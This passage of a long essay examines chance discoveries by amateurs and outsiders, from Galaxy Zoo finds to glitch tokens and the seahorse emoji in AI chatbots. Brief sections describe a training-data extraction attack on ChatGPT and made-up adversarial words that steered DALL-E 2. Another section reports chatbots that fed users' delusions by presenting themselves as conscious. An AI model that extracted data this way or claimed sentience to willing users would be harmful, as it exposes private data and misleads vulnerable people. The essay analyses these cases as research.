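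| Glitch tokens | 5 February 2023 | Within days, in the comments | Source of many strings within days; systematic test of the cause in 2024 |
| Seahorse emoji | 8 October 2024 | 7 September 2025, after 11 months | Test inside an open model about a month later |

Most of the delay came before anyone with the right skills took an interest. After that, a good first explanation took between a day and about a month. The glitch tokens were explained fastest because the people who found them could also test them and had already spent weeks on the problem before posting. All four cases are famous because somebody eventually responded, and the table can't include posts that nobody answered.

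### Users who test a system together

Groups of users sometimes investigate a fault without waiting for an expert. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, studied cases in which ordinary users found harmful behaviour in software they used every day. They describe a typical sequence in which somebody notices a problem and tells others, the group proposes and tests explanations, and in the best cases the company fixes the fault.

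In September 2020 Twitter users suspected that the program that cropped tall pictures for previews tended to show white faces rather than Black ones. They posted pictures with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, then swapped the faces and changed details such as the colour of a tie. Anyone could repeat the test with their own pictures, and the results were public.

In May 2021 Twitter published its own measurements in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm*. The program favoured white people over Black people by 4% compared with equal treatment, and women over men by 8%. Users were right that there was a difference, but the racial gap was much smaller than the most widely shared examples suggested. The company moved towards showing pictures whole. Users could detect the difference because they could vary the input and see the output immediately, but they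 could not run the program on the thousands of controlled pairs needed to measure the size of the effect.

This approach suits chatbots too, as the seahorse question showed, although varying answers and unannounced updates make a chatbot harder to test.

### Proposals for a standard route

For decades, the settled practice in software security has been to tell the company about a weakness privately, give it time to fix the problem, often 90 days, and then publish. Outsiders have done the same with language models. In July 2023 a group of researchers, including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print passages from its training data. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published in November.

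This data leak resembled a security flaw, but odd behaviour often doesn't. When OpenAI began paying for reports of security bugs in April 2023, it excluded problems with its models' output and directed people to a separate feedback form.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader system with three parts. Outsiders would fill in a standard report that lets a developer reproduce the problem and judge its urgency. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw, not only security bugs, and promise not to take legal action against people who looked for flaws in good faith. A shared body would pass each report on to everyone it might concern, because one flaw often affects several companies' models. For example, the seahorse emoji problem and the glitch tokens in borrowed vocabularies both affected models from more than one company.

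California has created a narrower route by law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to give the public and developers a way to report a "critical safety incident". The definition covers events such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, but not a model that flatters its users or keeps mentioning goblins.

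A standard report would have helped the user who complained about Microsoft's chatbot, since it would have recorded the version and the conversation and gone to somebody responsible for reading it. It would help less with an observation like van Arkel's. A form has fields for what kind of flaw the reporter has found and why it matters, and she did not know either, but she could post a picture on the Galaxy Zoo forum and ask about it.

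## Does the finder need a prepared mind?

Van Arkel could ask about the blue smudge without knowing what it was. This seems to conflict with the best-known remark about chance discovery, which the French chemist Louis Pasteur made in 1854. *On Serendipity in Science* (Copeland, 2017) quotes it as "chance favours only prepared minds". On this view, an accident leads to a discovery only if the person who sees it knows enough to realise what it might mean.

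In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a "serendipity pattern", in which a researcher observes an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" that leads to a new theory or extends an old one. The fact is unanticipated because nobody was looking for it, and strategic because it bears on theory. Anyone can stumble on something unanticipated, but seeing that it is anomalous takes some idea of what is normal, and seeing that it is strategic takes knowledge of the theories it might affect. Galaxy Zoo's tutorial had given van Arkel an idea of what is normal, but she had no way of knowing that the smudge was relevant to how long quasars shine.

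### Sorting the finds by type

Merton went on collecting examples for decades. His book with Elinor Barber, *The Travels and Adventures of Serendipity*, came out in 2004, after his death. It traces the word to a 1754 letter by Horace Walpole, who took it from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip. The princes kept discovering things they were not looking for, "by accidents and sagacity".

In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2018) started from Merton's archives and identified four types of serendipity and four mechanisms behind them. The types depend on whether the researcher was trying to solve a particular problem and on what the discovery solved.

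| Type | Was there a particular problem? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | Yes | That problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove after ten years of trying to make rubber withstand heat |
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Investigators of a mustard gas explosion noticed falling white blood cell counts, which led to chemotherapy |
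| Bushian | No | A problem that already existed | A chemist studying sugars noticed a sweet taste on his hands and found saccharin |
| Stephanian | No | A problem that came up later | A dropped flask held together because of a film inside it, which led to safety glass |

The examples are a poor guide to how common each type is. Merton acknowledged that many of the stories were exaggerated or apocryphal, and Yaqub required only that an example be plausible.

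The glitch tokens come closest to the Walpolian type, since Rumbelow and Watkins were working on a way to generate prompts when they found a fault in the vocabulary. But hardly anyone had been trying to fix that fault, so the find was more like a solution discovered before its problem. Yaqub's table has no place for a targeted search with that result. Teflon is hard to place for the same reason, because a chemist discovered it while looking for a refrigerant and it was at first too expensive to use.

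The Green Peas look Bushian. Nobody in van Arkel's thread was working on a scientific problem, but the galaxies turned out to bear on the old question of how galaxies in the early universe formed their stars. However, their classification depends on where the story starts, because from July 2008 Cardamone's volunteers were deliberately looking for Peas. Yaqub makes the same point about Goodyear, whose accident looks like pure luck to anyone who leaves out the ten years before it.

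Judged by the astronomers' purpose, which was to sort galaxies by shape, Hanny's Voorwerp was a Walpolian discovery, one made while looking for something else. But van Arkel herself had no scientific problem in mind, and neither did the users who asked chatbots for a seahorse emoji.

A more basic problem is that Yaqub classifies discoveries by the problems they solve, but the Voorwerp and the glitch tokens mattered at first because they were puzzles. Merton's pattern describes them better because it starts with a fact that doesn't fit expectations.

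Yaqub's four mechanisms are more useful than Pasteur's remark for deciding what a finder needs. Theory can make an observation stand out. Some people have habits or instruments that let them see what others miss. Errors, such as a spill, can produce something new, and a network can carry an observation to someone who can use it. Yaqub believes each mechanism is necessary to some degree and none is likely to be enough alone. Pasteur's remark covers only theory and, perhaps, the observer's habits.

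### A property of the community

Copeland argues that chance and good judgement usually enter a discovery at several points and involve several people, so looking for one person's flash of insight is the wrong way to understand serendipity. Nobody can call an observation serendipitous until its value is clear, which may take years. The psychiatrist John Cade noticed that lithium made guinea pigs lethargic, but that was only an interesting fact until he found that lithium also relieved mania in people. What counts as a surprise also depends on what a scientific community expects, including whom it expects to contribute knowledge.

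Her best evidence is a rare account of a missed discovery, published in 1958 by Bernard Barber and Renée Fox. Two scientists noticed that their laboratory rabbits' ears had gone floppy. Both were surprised and thought it worth following up, but only one pursued it far enough to discover that the enzyme papain had changed the cartilage in the ears. The other took up different research. The two were about equally prepared, so the difference came from what happened afterwards. Barber and Fox list several things that can get in the way, such as running out of rabbits, lack of time and fixed ideas about cartilage.

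This account suits Galaxy Zoo well, since the team had not expected volunteers to contribute anything beyond classifications. But if people can recognise serendipity only in hindsight, the account doesn't help a scientist choose which new forum posts to pursue. It also doesn't remove the need for knowledge. In a later text, Copeland writes that "perceptive wisdom" separates serendipity from good luck. That wisdom could belong to several people, so the dispute is about which of them needs it, and when.

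### The case for knowledge

Pasteur's own example was the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted, who in 1820 saw a compass needle move when an electric current flowed nearby. Pasteur pointed out that the needle took a different position from the one the Earth's magnetism would give it. Someone who did not know where a compass should point would have seen the needle move without finding it unusual.

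Other examples in Yaqub's collection show how previous work can prepare a person for a particular accident. In the 1920s, a drop from Alexander Fleming's runny nose fell on a dish of bacteria and dissolved some of them. He had discovered lysozyme, and the experience made him alert to the contaminant that turned out to be penicillin. In 1912, about 500 people heard a lecture at which William Ramsay passed electricity through his newly discovered gases to show their colours. Only Georges Claude saw that neon could be used to make a commercial lamp.

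Knowledge also protects people from false surprises, such as the image faults and ordinary blue blobs that Galaxy Zoo's astronomers had to rule out.

### Lintott's case against it

Chris Lintott, who co-founded Galaxy Zoo, argues nearly the opposite in his book *The Crowd and the Cosmos*. According to a Science News review, *An astrophysicist honors citizen scientists in the age of big data*, he thinks amateurs are best placed to notice something unusual in a huge set of images, because experts tend to be too focused on the task and computers may not have been trained to pick out anything odd.

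One historical case favours a finder with different training from the specialists over one with no training. In the early 1980s, specialists in the digestive system believed that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Robin Warren, a pathologist, kept seeing bacteria in samples from patients with gastritis. He struggled to interest the specialists until a junior doctor, Barry Marshall, joined him, and the two later won a Nobel Prize for showing that the bacteria cause ulcers. Warren was free of the specialists' assumption, but he examined tissue under a microscope for a living.

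Better support comes from experiments on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on something else. In the best-known one, people counted a team's basketball passes, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

### A gorilla in a lung scan

Those viewers were doing an unfamiliar task. To find out whether experts do better in their own field, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. Radiologists do this routinely. Each searched five sets of CT scans, which show the body in thin slices. The experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into several slices of the last set.

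Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not notice the gorilla. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. Drew told Spiegel (2013) that they "don't see that it's a gorilla" because they are not looking for one. He concluded that what professional searchers see depends partly on the instructions they are given.

This is good evidence that even highly trained people can miss something large and strange when they are concentrating on a task, even if their eyes land on it. It doesn't show that an untrained person would have seen it. Drew and colleagues also tested 25 people without medical training, and all 25 missed the gorilla. They were worse at finding nodules too, so the search probably absorbed them at least as much.

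Four of the 49 people noticed the gorilla, and all four were radiologists. If training made no difference, that would happen about one time in 20. This result hints that training helped, but four people are too few to be sure. Hults, Ding and colleagues also conclude in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024), a review of 14 medical papers, that the study gives no clear evidence on expertise.

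The experiment tests only noticing, because everyone knows that a gorilla doesn't belong in a lung. Van Arkel's smudge was harder to recognize as unusual, because a viewer also had to decide whether it belonged in the image.

### Do experts miss more than novices?

The clearest experimental support for Lintott comes from a fingerprint study. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) had 40 professional fingerprint analysts and 40 novices compare six pairs of prints. One print in the last pair contained a gorilla. For half the participants, it was about a centimetre high, in a smudged or unremarkable part of the margin. For the others, it covered nearly the whole print and looked like thicker ridges, as if the finger had pressed harder there.

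| | Analysts who noticed | Novices who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Small gorilla | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Large gorilla | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The difference for the small gorilla could easily be chance, but the difference for the large one probably isn't. The analysts were much better at the actual task, answering 93% correctly against 69%. They also spent about twice as long on the last pair, so they did not miss the gorilla through haste. Robson and Tangen think the analysts had learned to ignore differences in pressure, which don't help identify whose finger made a print.

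The result has weaknesses. It counts people as noticing the gorilla even if they mentioned it only when the experimenters asked follow-up questions. If only those who mentioned it during the comparison count, neither difference is significant. The analysts were also about twice as old as the novices on average, and inattentional blindness can increase with age.

Studies in other fields have found experts both worse and better than novices at noticing the unexpected. Hults and colleagues describe a study in which medical students and anaesthesiologists watched a video of a simulated bowel operation. Of the students, 83% noticed the patient's head move, compared with 42% of the anaesthesiologists. But in a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to see a gun on the car's dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers.

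One way to reconcile these results is that experts overlook what their work has taught them to ignore, such as pressure in a fingerprint, and notice what it has taught them to watch for, such as a gun. This is plausible, but the combined evidence doesn't confirm it. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants. On average, 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object. The odds of missing it were 1.33 times as high for novices (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 2.28). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the studies are compatible with an advantage for either group. Whether the object was relevant to the experts' field made no notable difference. The studies were few and mostly small.

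Lintott is right that a task can blind experts, but Galaxy Zoo's volunteers also had a task, and the experiments don't show that amateurs are less blind than experts when both have the same task.

Experts can also make a habit of looking beyond their task. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review by Hults and colleagues of research on how doctors read scans, points out that radiologists learn to detect incidental findings, which are signs of illness other than the one they are checking for. Some have search strategies for this. Even so, in one study the review covers, 33 of 50 radiologists searching for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass in the same scan.

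Hults and colleagues suggest that if inattentional blindness does cause medical errors, a second review by people with different expectations or goals might help. This may be a better way to put Lintott's point. Outsiders are useful because they look for something different, and a lack of training is only one reason someone might do that.

### How the two views fare on the cases

Van Arkel's discovery supports Lintott's view about noticing. She needed no astronomy to see that the smudge was unlike anything in the tutorial, while Keel had the knowledge but was looking for something else. Pasteur's view better fits what followed, because only people who understood emission lines could tell that the smudge was strange by astronomers' standards.

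The Pea hunters show that preparation can come after noticing. They began with a joke about a colour that anyone could see, and several of them learned to read spectra only afterwards. They put hundreds of Peas side by side because they enjoyed it. Professionals already had the knowledge but had described only individual Peas, probably because they had no reason to compare so many.

The glitch tokens are the best modern support for Pasteur's view. Rumbelow and Watkins needed technical skill to cluster the embeddings, and they found the strings odd only because they knew what to expect in the middle of a cluster. But knowledge was not enough by itself, since a LessWrong user had already used " SolidGoldMagikarp" without publicly asking whether other tokens behaved the same way.

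Noticing the seahorse emoji mistake took the least preparation. A chatbot's mistakes are in ordinary language and pictures, so any user can see that a unicorn isn't a seahorse. Explaining the mistake still took people who understood embeddings.

### One person or several?

In some of Yaqub's examples, too, one person noticed the finding and someone else explained it. A nurse saw that babies with jaundice recovered faster when they lay near a sunny window, and hospitals now treat newborn jaundice with light. A technician noticed flies gathering around the urine of animals without a pancreas, and the urine turned out to be full of sugar. Penzias and Wilson detected radiation left over from the early universe but understood it only after contacting physicists who knew the theory.

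Yaqub attributes the nurse's and the technician's observations more to the systems they worked in than to any theory. Hospitals and laboratories expect staff to watch closely and tell others what they see. Galaxy Zoo's forum did something similar for people who didn't work in astronomy.

However, the same people can do both the noticing and the recognising. Rumbelow and Watkins did, so they didn't have to wait as van Arkel did. Dividing the work makes more sense when the person most likely to see something can't test it.

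For Pasteur, a prepared mind meant knowledge of the subject. Ponti, Skarpeti and Kestemont (2022), in *AI and Citizen Science for Serendipity*, suggest that for volunteers in citizen science it may instead mean openness and curiosity. This fits van Arkel, who asked about something her task gave her no reason to mention. It fits less well with one of the paper's own examples, the protein-folding game Foldit, which Kestemont plays. Experienced Foldit players solve new types of puzzle more efficiently because they can separate the unfamiliar parts from the ones they have met before, which is knowledge in Pasteur's sense.

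People can also become more open to surprises once they know that surprises happen. Van Arkel had no such example when she found the Voorwerp, but after it became famous, Galaxy Zoo's volunteers knew that a picture might contain something nobody had asked about. *Managing the Public to Manage Data* (Darch, 2014) quotes one volunteer who said the object "gives me hope that even someone like me" could make a discovery. If such a volunteer missed something odd, psychologists would no longer call it inattentional blindness, because the volunteer was already partly looking for it.

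Ponti and colleagues offer their proposal as a perspective and don't test it. It is hard to test on past finds, because the main evidence that van Arkel was unusually curious is that she asked the question. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers would have to measure people's curiosity before showing them the pictures, then see who reported the odd ones. Nobody did that for van Arkel or the other volunteers who saw the same galaxy and moved on.

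## How often are crowd finds mistaken or over-read?

People who look for surprises also report many false ones. Nobody has measured how often this happens across crowd finds, but a few projects kept counts, and most of their candidates failed.

Some candidate discoveries are artefacts, such as a camera fault that looks like an object. A second picture of the same spot usually exposes these. In other cases the effect is real but people give it the wrong cause. Choosing between two possible causes takes an experiment whose result would differ depending on which is right. Sometimes people see a pattern that isn't there, such as a face in a cloud, which psychologists call pareidolia. Such a pattern tends to fade when somebody counts every case, including the unremarkable ones.

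### Green things that were not Peas

Nine of the ten things in the forum moderator's collage only looked green. According to Galaxy Zoo's history of the Peas, two were satellite trails, one was possibly a meteor trail, two were nebulae and four came from faults in the pictures.

Nowell's check of spectra confirmed only 53 of the 300 or so images in the Pea thread, roughly one in six. The true share may have been higher, because the survey had no spectrum for some objects. Some of the others were ordinary stars rather than artefacts, which people had posted to a joke thread that had no criteria yet.

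Computers produce false candidates too. The VASCO project compares sky surveys from the 1950s with modern ones to find stars that have vanished or appeared. In *Launching the VASCO citizen science project*, Villarroel, Pelckmans and colleagues (2020) started with 150,000 candidates from a computer comparison of catalogues. They removed entries close to bright stars, where the telescope's structure creates spikes of light, and entries that matched nothing on the original photographs, which left 68,632.

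Meanwhile, VASCO's volunteers had examined 12,000 pairs of images from the unfiltered list and classed 713 objects, about 6%, as "vanished". The team itself had inspected about 15% of the list and found only around 100 sources of the kind that interested it most, red points that nearly always appeared at a single date. These made up about 0.4% of what it inspected. The team and the volunteers used different criteria, so the gap doesn't measure the volunteers' errors, but a "vanished" label clearly needed further checking.

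### Did more galaxies turn one way?

Galaxy Zoo's volunteers found more anticlockwise spirals than clockwise ones. Astronomers expect equal numbers, since a galaxy that looks clockwise from our side would look anticlockwise from the other. The project's leaders announced the preliminary result on the volunteers' forum, and the press reported it under headlines such as Astronomy's *Galaxy Zoo finds universe is left-handed*.

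The excess of anticlockwise spirals was too large to be chance. Among spirals where at least 80% of voters agreed on the direction, 18,471 were classed as anticlockwise and 17,100 as clockwise. If each direction were a coin toss, the anticlockwise count among N galaxies would have a standard deviation of √(N/4), which is about 94 here. The actual count was 686 above half, more than seven standard deviations.

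The excess of anticlockwise spirals could be real or could come from bias in the viewers. In Galaxy Zoo's *The Bias Study* (2007), the team told volunteers that psychologists it had consulted saw no reason why anticlockwise spirals should be easier to see, but that it wanted to check. Mirroring a picture reverses the spiral's apparent direction, so if the sky really held more anticlockwise spirals, the mirrored pictures would produce more clockwise votes, whereas biased viewers would still favour anticlockwise.

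Kate Land, Anže Slosar and colleagues published the test in *Galaxy Zoo: The large-scale spin statistics of spiral galaxies* (2008). They chose all the objects on which voters had agreed most strongly and a random 5% of the rest, 91,303 in total. They added black-and-white, vertically mirrored and diagonally mirrored versions of each to the website. Each image received an average of 22 votes between 28 November 2007 and 5 January 2008.

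The team had to use the black-and-white pictures as the control. They had meant to show the original pictures again for this purpose but left them out because of a miscommunication, as Land and Slosar admitted in Galaxy Zoo's *In the eye of the beholder?* (2008). They couldn't use the old votes because volunteers' habits had changed and people now clicked "star or don't know" more often. The black-and-white pictures were a suitable substitute because removing the colour did not change how people chose between the two directions.

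| | Average clockwise vote | Average anticlockwise vote | Anticlockwise share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white, not mirrored | 5.5% | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| Mirrored | 5.6% | 5.9% | 51.3% |
| Mirrored, if the whole excess were real | 6.0% | 5.5% | 47.8% |

Anticlockwise stayed ahead after mirroring, so most of the excess came from the viewers. A rough estimate of their bias assumes that it adds b to the anticlockwise share in both versions, while a real excess adds r before mirroring and subtracts r afterwards. Then b is half the sum of the two departures from 50%, about 1.7 percentage points, and r is half their difference, about 0.5 points. The uncertainty in r is about 0.3 points, so the test showed no clear sign of a real excess but couldn't exclude a small one. Land and colleagues' upper limit on a real excess, at 95% confidence, was a little over half the excess in the original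 classifications.

They also counted the galaxies in a random sample that passed the 80% rule in each version. Before mirroring, 923 anticlockwise and 839 clockwise spirals passed. After mirroring, the counts were 905 and 864. When they kept only galaxies that passed in both versions, 739 were left in each direction.

The team disagreed about the cause of the bias. Land thought the anticlockwise button attracted extra clicks because it was in the middle. Lintott replied in the comments that this couldn't explain why the physicist Michael Longo had earlier reported the same excess, since Longo's classifiers had not used the site.

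Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, traced the extra anticlockwise votes to disagreement over whether faint galaxies were spirals at all. Volunteers almost never disagreed about which way a spiral turned, but those who thought a faint galaxy was a spiral chose anticlockwise slightly more often. Their votes would otherwise have gone to "elliptical" or "edge-on", so any list of galaxies with a high spiral vote contained too many anticlockwise ones. When a program judged the direction but people still chose the spirals, a weaker excess remained. It disappeared when a program that ignored direction chose the spirals too. Hayes and colleagues did not find out why unsure volunteers leaned towards anticlockwise.

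A few researchers still argue for a real asymmetry. Their best argument, in *Reanalysis of the spin direction distribution of Galaxy Zoo SDSS spiral galaxies* (2023), is that a bias in choosing spirals should favour the same direction everywhere, whereas the excess they report reverses in opposite halves of the sky. Patel and Desmond (2024), in *No evidence for anisotropy in galaxy spin directions*, tested for this reversal in every public dataset, accepting the published directions as correct. They compared each dataset with 50,000 simulated copies that kept the galaxies in place but assigned their directions at random. No dataset departed from an even distribution by more than three standard deviations, and Patel and Desmond attribute the contrary claims to flawed statistics. After a new claim about another survey, Stiskalek and Desmond (2024), in *Symmetry in Hyper Suprime-Cam galaxy spin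 directions*, found no significant evidence there either.

The sceptics have the stronger argument, because the reversal mostly disappears under a test that accounts for the many directions one could search. But the bias was a real finding about the volunteers, and only a project with millions of votes could have measured it.

### Boyajian's Star

In 2015 a star flagged by volunteers on Planet Hunters, Galaxy Zoo's sister project, became world news because of an explanation that most astronomers thought unlikely. The volunteers had noticed more than three years earlier that the star, KIC 8462852, dimmed at irregular intervals. One dip lasted almost a week and cut its light by 15%, and a later series of dips reached 22%. A planet the size of Jupiter would block about 0.4%.

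Tabetha Boyajian, then a postdoctoral researcher at Yale, and her team first confirmed that the dips did not come from the Kepler telescope or the processing of its data. They also searched for similar stars and found more than 1,000 objects that had dimmed by over 10% for at least an hour and a half. When they inspected these by eye, all except KIC 8462852 turned out to be pairs of stars eclipsing each other or stars with large dark spots. In *Planet Hunters X. KIC 8462852* (2015), Boyajian, LaCourse and colleagues considered many explanations and preferred a family of comets breaking up near the star.

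Boyajian was still looking for ideas when she showed the data to the astronomer Jason Wright. As they recall in Scientific American's *Have Aliens Built Huge Structures around Boyajian's Star?*, he suggested alien technology. In the 1960s the physicist Freeman Dyson had proposed that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with energy-collecting structures. Wright and his colleagues treated Boyajian's star as a target for a search for such structures in *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. IV* (2015).

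The Atlantic published the story on 13 October 2015, and Popular Science picked it up the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post. Wright had told The Atlantic that "Aliens should always be the very last hypothesis you consider", as quoted in Big Think's *Why Scientists Are Speculating About 'Alien Superstructures' Around an Irregular Star*. He added that the data looked like something an alien civilisation might build. *Astronomical Anomalies* (2023) describes how hundreds of newspapers, blogs and documentaries then played up the megastructures and barely mentioned dust.

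*The strange star discovered by Planet Hunters* (Schaefer, 2017) reported that there was still no convincing explanation in March 2017. The star began to dip again that May, and this time astronomers were ready to observe it. A crowdfunding campaign had paid for some of the monitoring. A solid structure should block all colours of light equally, while fine dust blocks more blue than red. *The First Post-Kepler Brightness Dips of KIC 8462852* (Boyajian, Alonso and colleagues, 2018) found that the dips, 1% to 2.5% deep, were deeper in blue. This ruled out opaque material as the main cause and matched dust grains much smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. Changes in the star itself remained possible, and the colours of its slower, long-term dimming were still unknown.

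Astronomers still don't know where the dust comes from. Madurga-Favieres, Strøm and colleagues again treat comets or fragments of larger bodies as the leading explanation in *Evidence for a giant companion orbiting Tabby's star* (2026). In data from a later NASA telescope, they found a single smooth dip from September 2019 that looks like a giant planet crossing the star. Such a planet could have sent comets inwards. But the evidence for its mass, which comes from the star's movement, is only 2.3 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a signal that strong about one time in 50.

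The supposed planet also looks 60 to 70% wider than a cool planet of its mass should be. Zhu and Liu (2026), in *The anomalously large transiting planet around Boyajian's star*, suggest that a ring of debris makes it look larger, though a ringed planet fits the data only slightly better. They note that no explanation of the irregular dips is generally accepted. *Revisiting orbital recurrence in the dimmings of Boyajian's star (KIC 8462852)* (2026) examines whether families of dips recur with an orbital period even though single dips don't.

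The volunteers were right that the star was strange. Wright's suggestion was also legitimate because measurements could test it, and the publicity helped pay for those measurements. The mistake was presenting the least likely explanation as the main one.

### What was " petertodd"?

Watkins's posts about the glitch token " petertodd" report a measurable effect and add an interpretation that is much harder to test. He asked several GPT-3 models for poems, stories and lists of associations, and the replies often made " petertodd" a sinister figure and " Leilan" a kindly goddess. Watkins treated the two as opposites and discussed them in terms of Jungian archetypes.

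He quoted the most striking replies in the posts, but he also published the reply files and control runs, which makes his work much easier to check than most reports about strange chatbots.

The link between the two tokens was real. " Leilan" appeared in half of the 2,000 " petertodd" poems, so readers did not imagine it. Its cause is uncertain. Both tokens were rare in training, so the model may have represented them in similar ways, but nobody outside OpenAI could compare their embeddings to check.

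The sinister character is weaker evidence. A request for a poem or story about an unfamiliar name prompts the model to invent a character, and stories often have villains. The name may also have carried real associations, because the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd had taken part in bitter online arguments about the currency. Watkins also varied his prompts, and the famous spelled-out message about nothing being fair came from one such variation, so it is a poor guide to what the token usually produced.

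One defense is that exploration has to come before testing. Nobody would have known to count " Leilan" if Watkins had not first read a lot of odd poems. Exploration becomes a problem only when people treat its most dramatic results as test results.

### DALL-E 2's hidden vocabulary

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, released in 2022, often wrote nonsense when users asked for pictures containing text. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022), Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis used some of this nonsense as prompts. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds, and another string produced insects. Combining the two with the word "eating" produced birds eating insects. They suggested that the model had a hidden vocabulary. People on Twitter soon claimed that DALL-E 2 had invented a secret language.

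Researcher Benjamin Hilton repeated the experiment and posted the results. The string for insects sometimes produced other animals, and adding a phrase such as "3D render" could completely change the subject of the image. He concluded that the results looked more like random noise than a language.

Hilton was right that there was no language, but "noise" doesn't explain why one string kept producing birds. Another user pointed out that DALL-E 2 splits "Apoploe" into pieces that include "apo" and "plo", which begin the names of two bird families, Apodidae and Ploceidae. The string resembled the Latin names in captions of bird photographs. Raphaël Millière then used the same principle to make such words on purpose in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022). One word, made from pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, produced images of birds.

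Daras and Dimakis had found a real effect but overstated it. Because the model processed text in pieces, an unfamiliar word could still carry some meaning from its parts. These hints were weak and other words in the prompt could easily outweigh them, so the effect was unreliable.

### Chatbots that seemed to awaken

In 2025 many people came to believe that a chatbot had become conscious while talking to them, or had revealed a hidden self. Rolling Stone and the New York Times described users who lost touch with friends and family as these beliefs grew. In September, Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on LessWrong, based on online posts by such users and their chatbots. Most cases involved GPT-4o, and many dated from that spring. The chatbots kept returning to spirals, recursion and mysterious symbols, and some users shared texts for others to paste into their own chatbots.

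The similar themes are a real pattern, and Anthropic found related ones when it left two copies of Claude to talk, but they don't show that a mind had woken up. The models had learned from a lot of writing about conscious machines, and they tend to go along with the user. The posted conversations were usually long, as with Sydney, so each reply built on what the user had already encouraged. Lu and colleagues' work supports this account, since they found that these were the kinds of conversations that drew models away from the assistant character.

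A chatbot's claim to be conscious is very poor evidence that it is, because the model would probably produce the same words in the same conversation whether or not it had any experience. Believers are still not foolish to raise the possibility of conscious AI, which some philosophers and AI researchers take seriously.

In 2026, Moore, Mehta and colleagues published *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study of nearly 400,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. These people came forward because they had been harmed, so the figures don't apply to ordinary users.

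Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a wider range of problems in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), they estimate that about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. A program made these judgements. The category includes every sort of false belief, so the estimate is not a rate of "awakenings". Even a rare problem affects many people at this scale, though.

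### Testing one reading

The claim that " petertodd" makes a model write darker poems than other glitch tokens do is a good example of a reading that people could have tested. A fair test would go like this:

1. Before reading any new poems, the testers write down what counts as dark, such as a poem in which a character threatens, harms or kills someone.
2. They fix one prompt, "Write a poem about" followed by the token, and use the same model and temperature throughout.
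3. They choose control tokens. Other glitch tokens show whether darkness belongs to " petertodd" or to glitch tokens in general, and ordinary usernames show what the model does with any unfamiliar name.
4. They generate fresh poems, because the ones that suggested the idea are bound to agree with it.
5. People who can't see which token produced each poem judge all of them. The testers report every result, including cheerful poems, refusals and any other prompts they tried.

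Suppose they generate 100 poems for " petertodd" and 100 for each of 19 other glitch tokens, and " petertodd" has the most dark ones. If it were no different from the others, it would still come top one time in 20. In general, with k control tokens the chance is

p = 1 / (k + 1)

so 99 controls would make the same result much more convincing.

This calculation works only if the testers name " petertodd" before they see the results. Rumbelow and Watkins's original list had 133 "truly weird" tokens, and one of them will always have the darkest poems. Testing all 133 separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, should produce six or seven false alarms. Patel and Desmond had to allow for the same problem when they searched the sky for a preferred direction, because trying more directions makes it more likely that one of them will show a pattern by chance.

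Watkins's " Leilan" count does well by these standards. He used a fixed prompt and many replies, and a computer can check whether a poem contains the name. Testing the claim about darkness requires the judges and fresh poems, which nobody outside OpenAI can generate any more. The best remaining option is to give the published replies and the control runs, with the names removed, to people who have never heard of " petertodd".

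## Do outsiders find things that designed searches miss?

Hanny's Voorwerp, the Green Peas and the first glitch tokens can't show that outsiders see what designed searches miss, because all of them are successes. Oddities that nobody reported are missing from the record, and those that a designed search found during routine work rarely become stories. A fair comparison would have to estimate how many oddities each approach misses.

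### The chance that nobody reports it

If each person who sees an oddity reports it with probability p, independently of everyone else, the chance that at least one of n viewers reports it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula applies to rare behaviour in a model's continuations.

By Keel's account, about 12 volunteers saw the picture of the Voorwerp and two of them asked about it, which would give each viewer about a 1 in 6 chance of reporting it. At that rate, the chance of at least one report from 12 viewers is 1 − (5/6)¹², or about 89%, so Galaxy Zoo would seldom miss such an object.

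This value of p is too high, since we know about the Voorwerp only because someone reported it. If 100 equally odd objects were each seen by 12 people and the true p were 1%, about 11 would be reported and the other 89 would stay unknown. An estimate of p from any one of those 11 would be at least 1/12, more than eight times the true value.

Part of this bias can be corrected. Among objects with at least one report, the average number of reports is

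np / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

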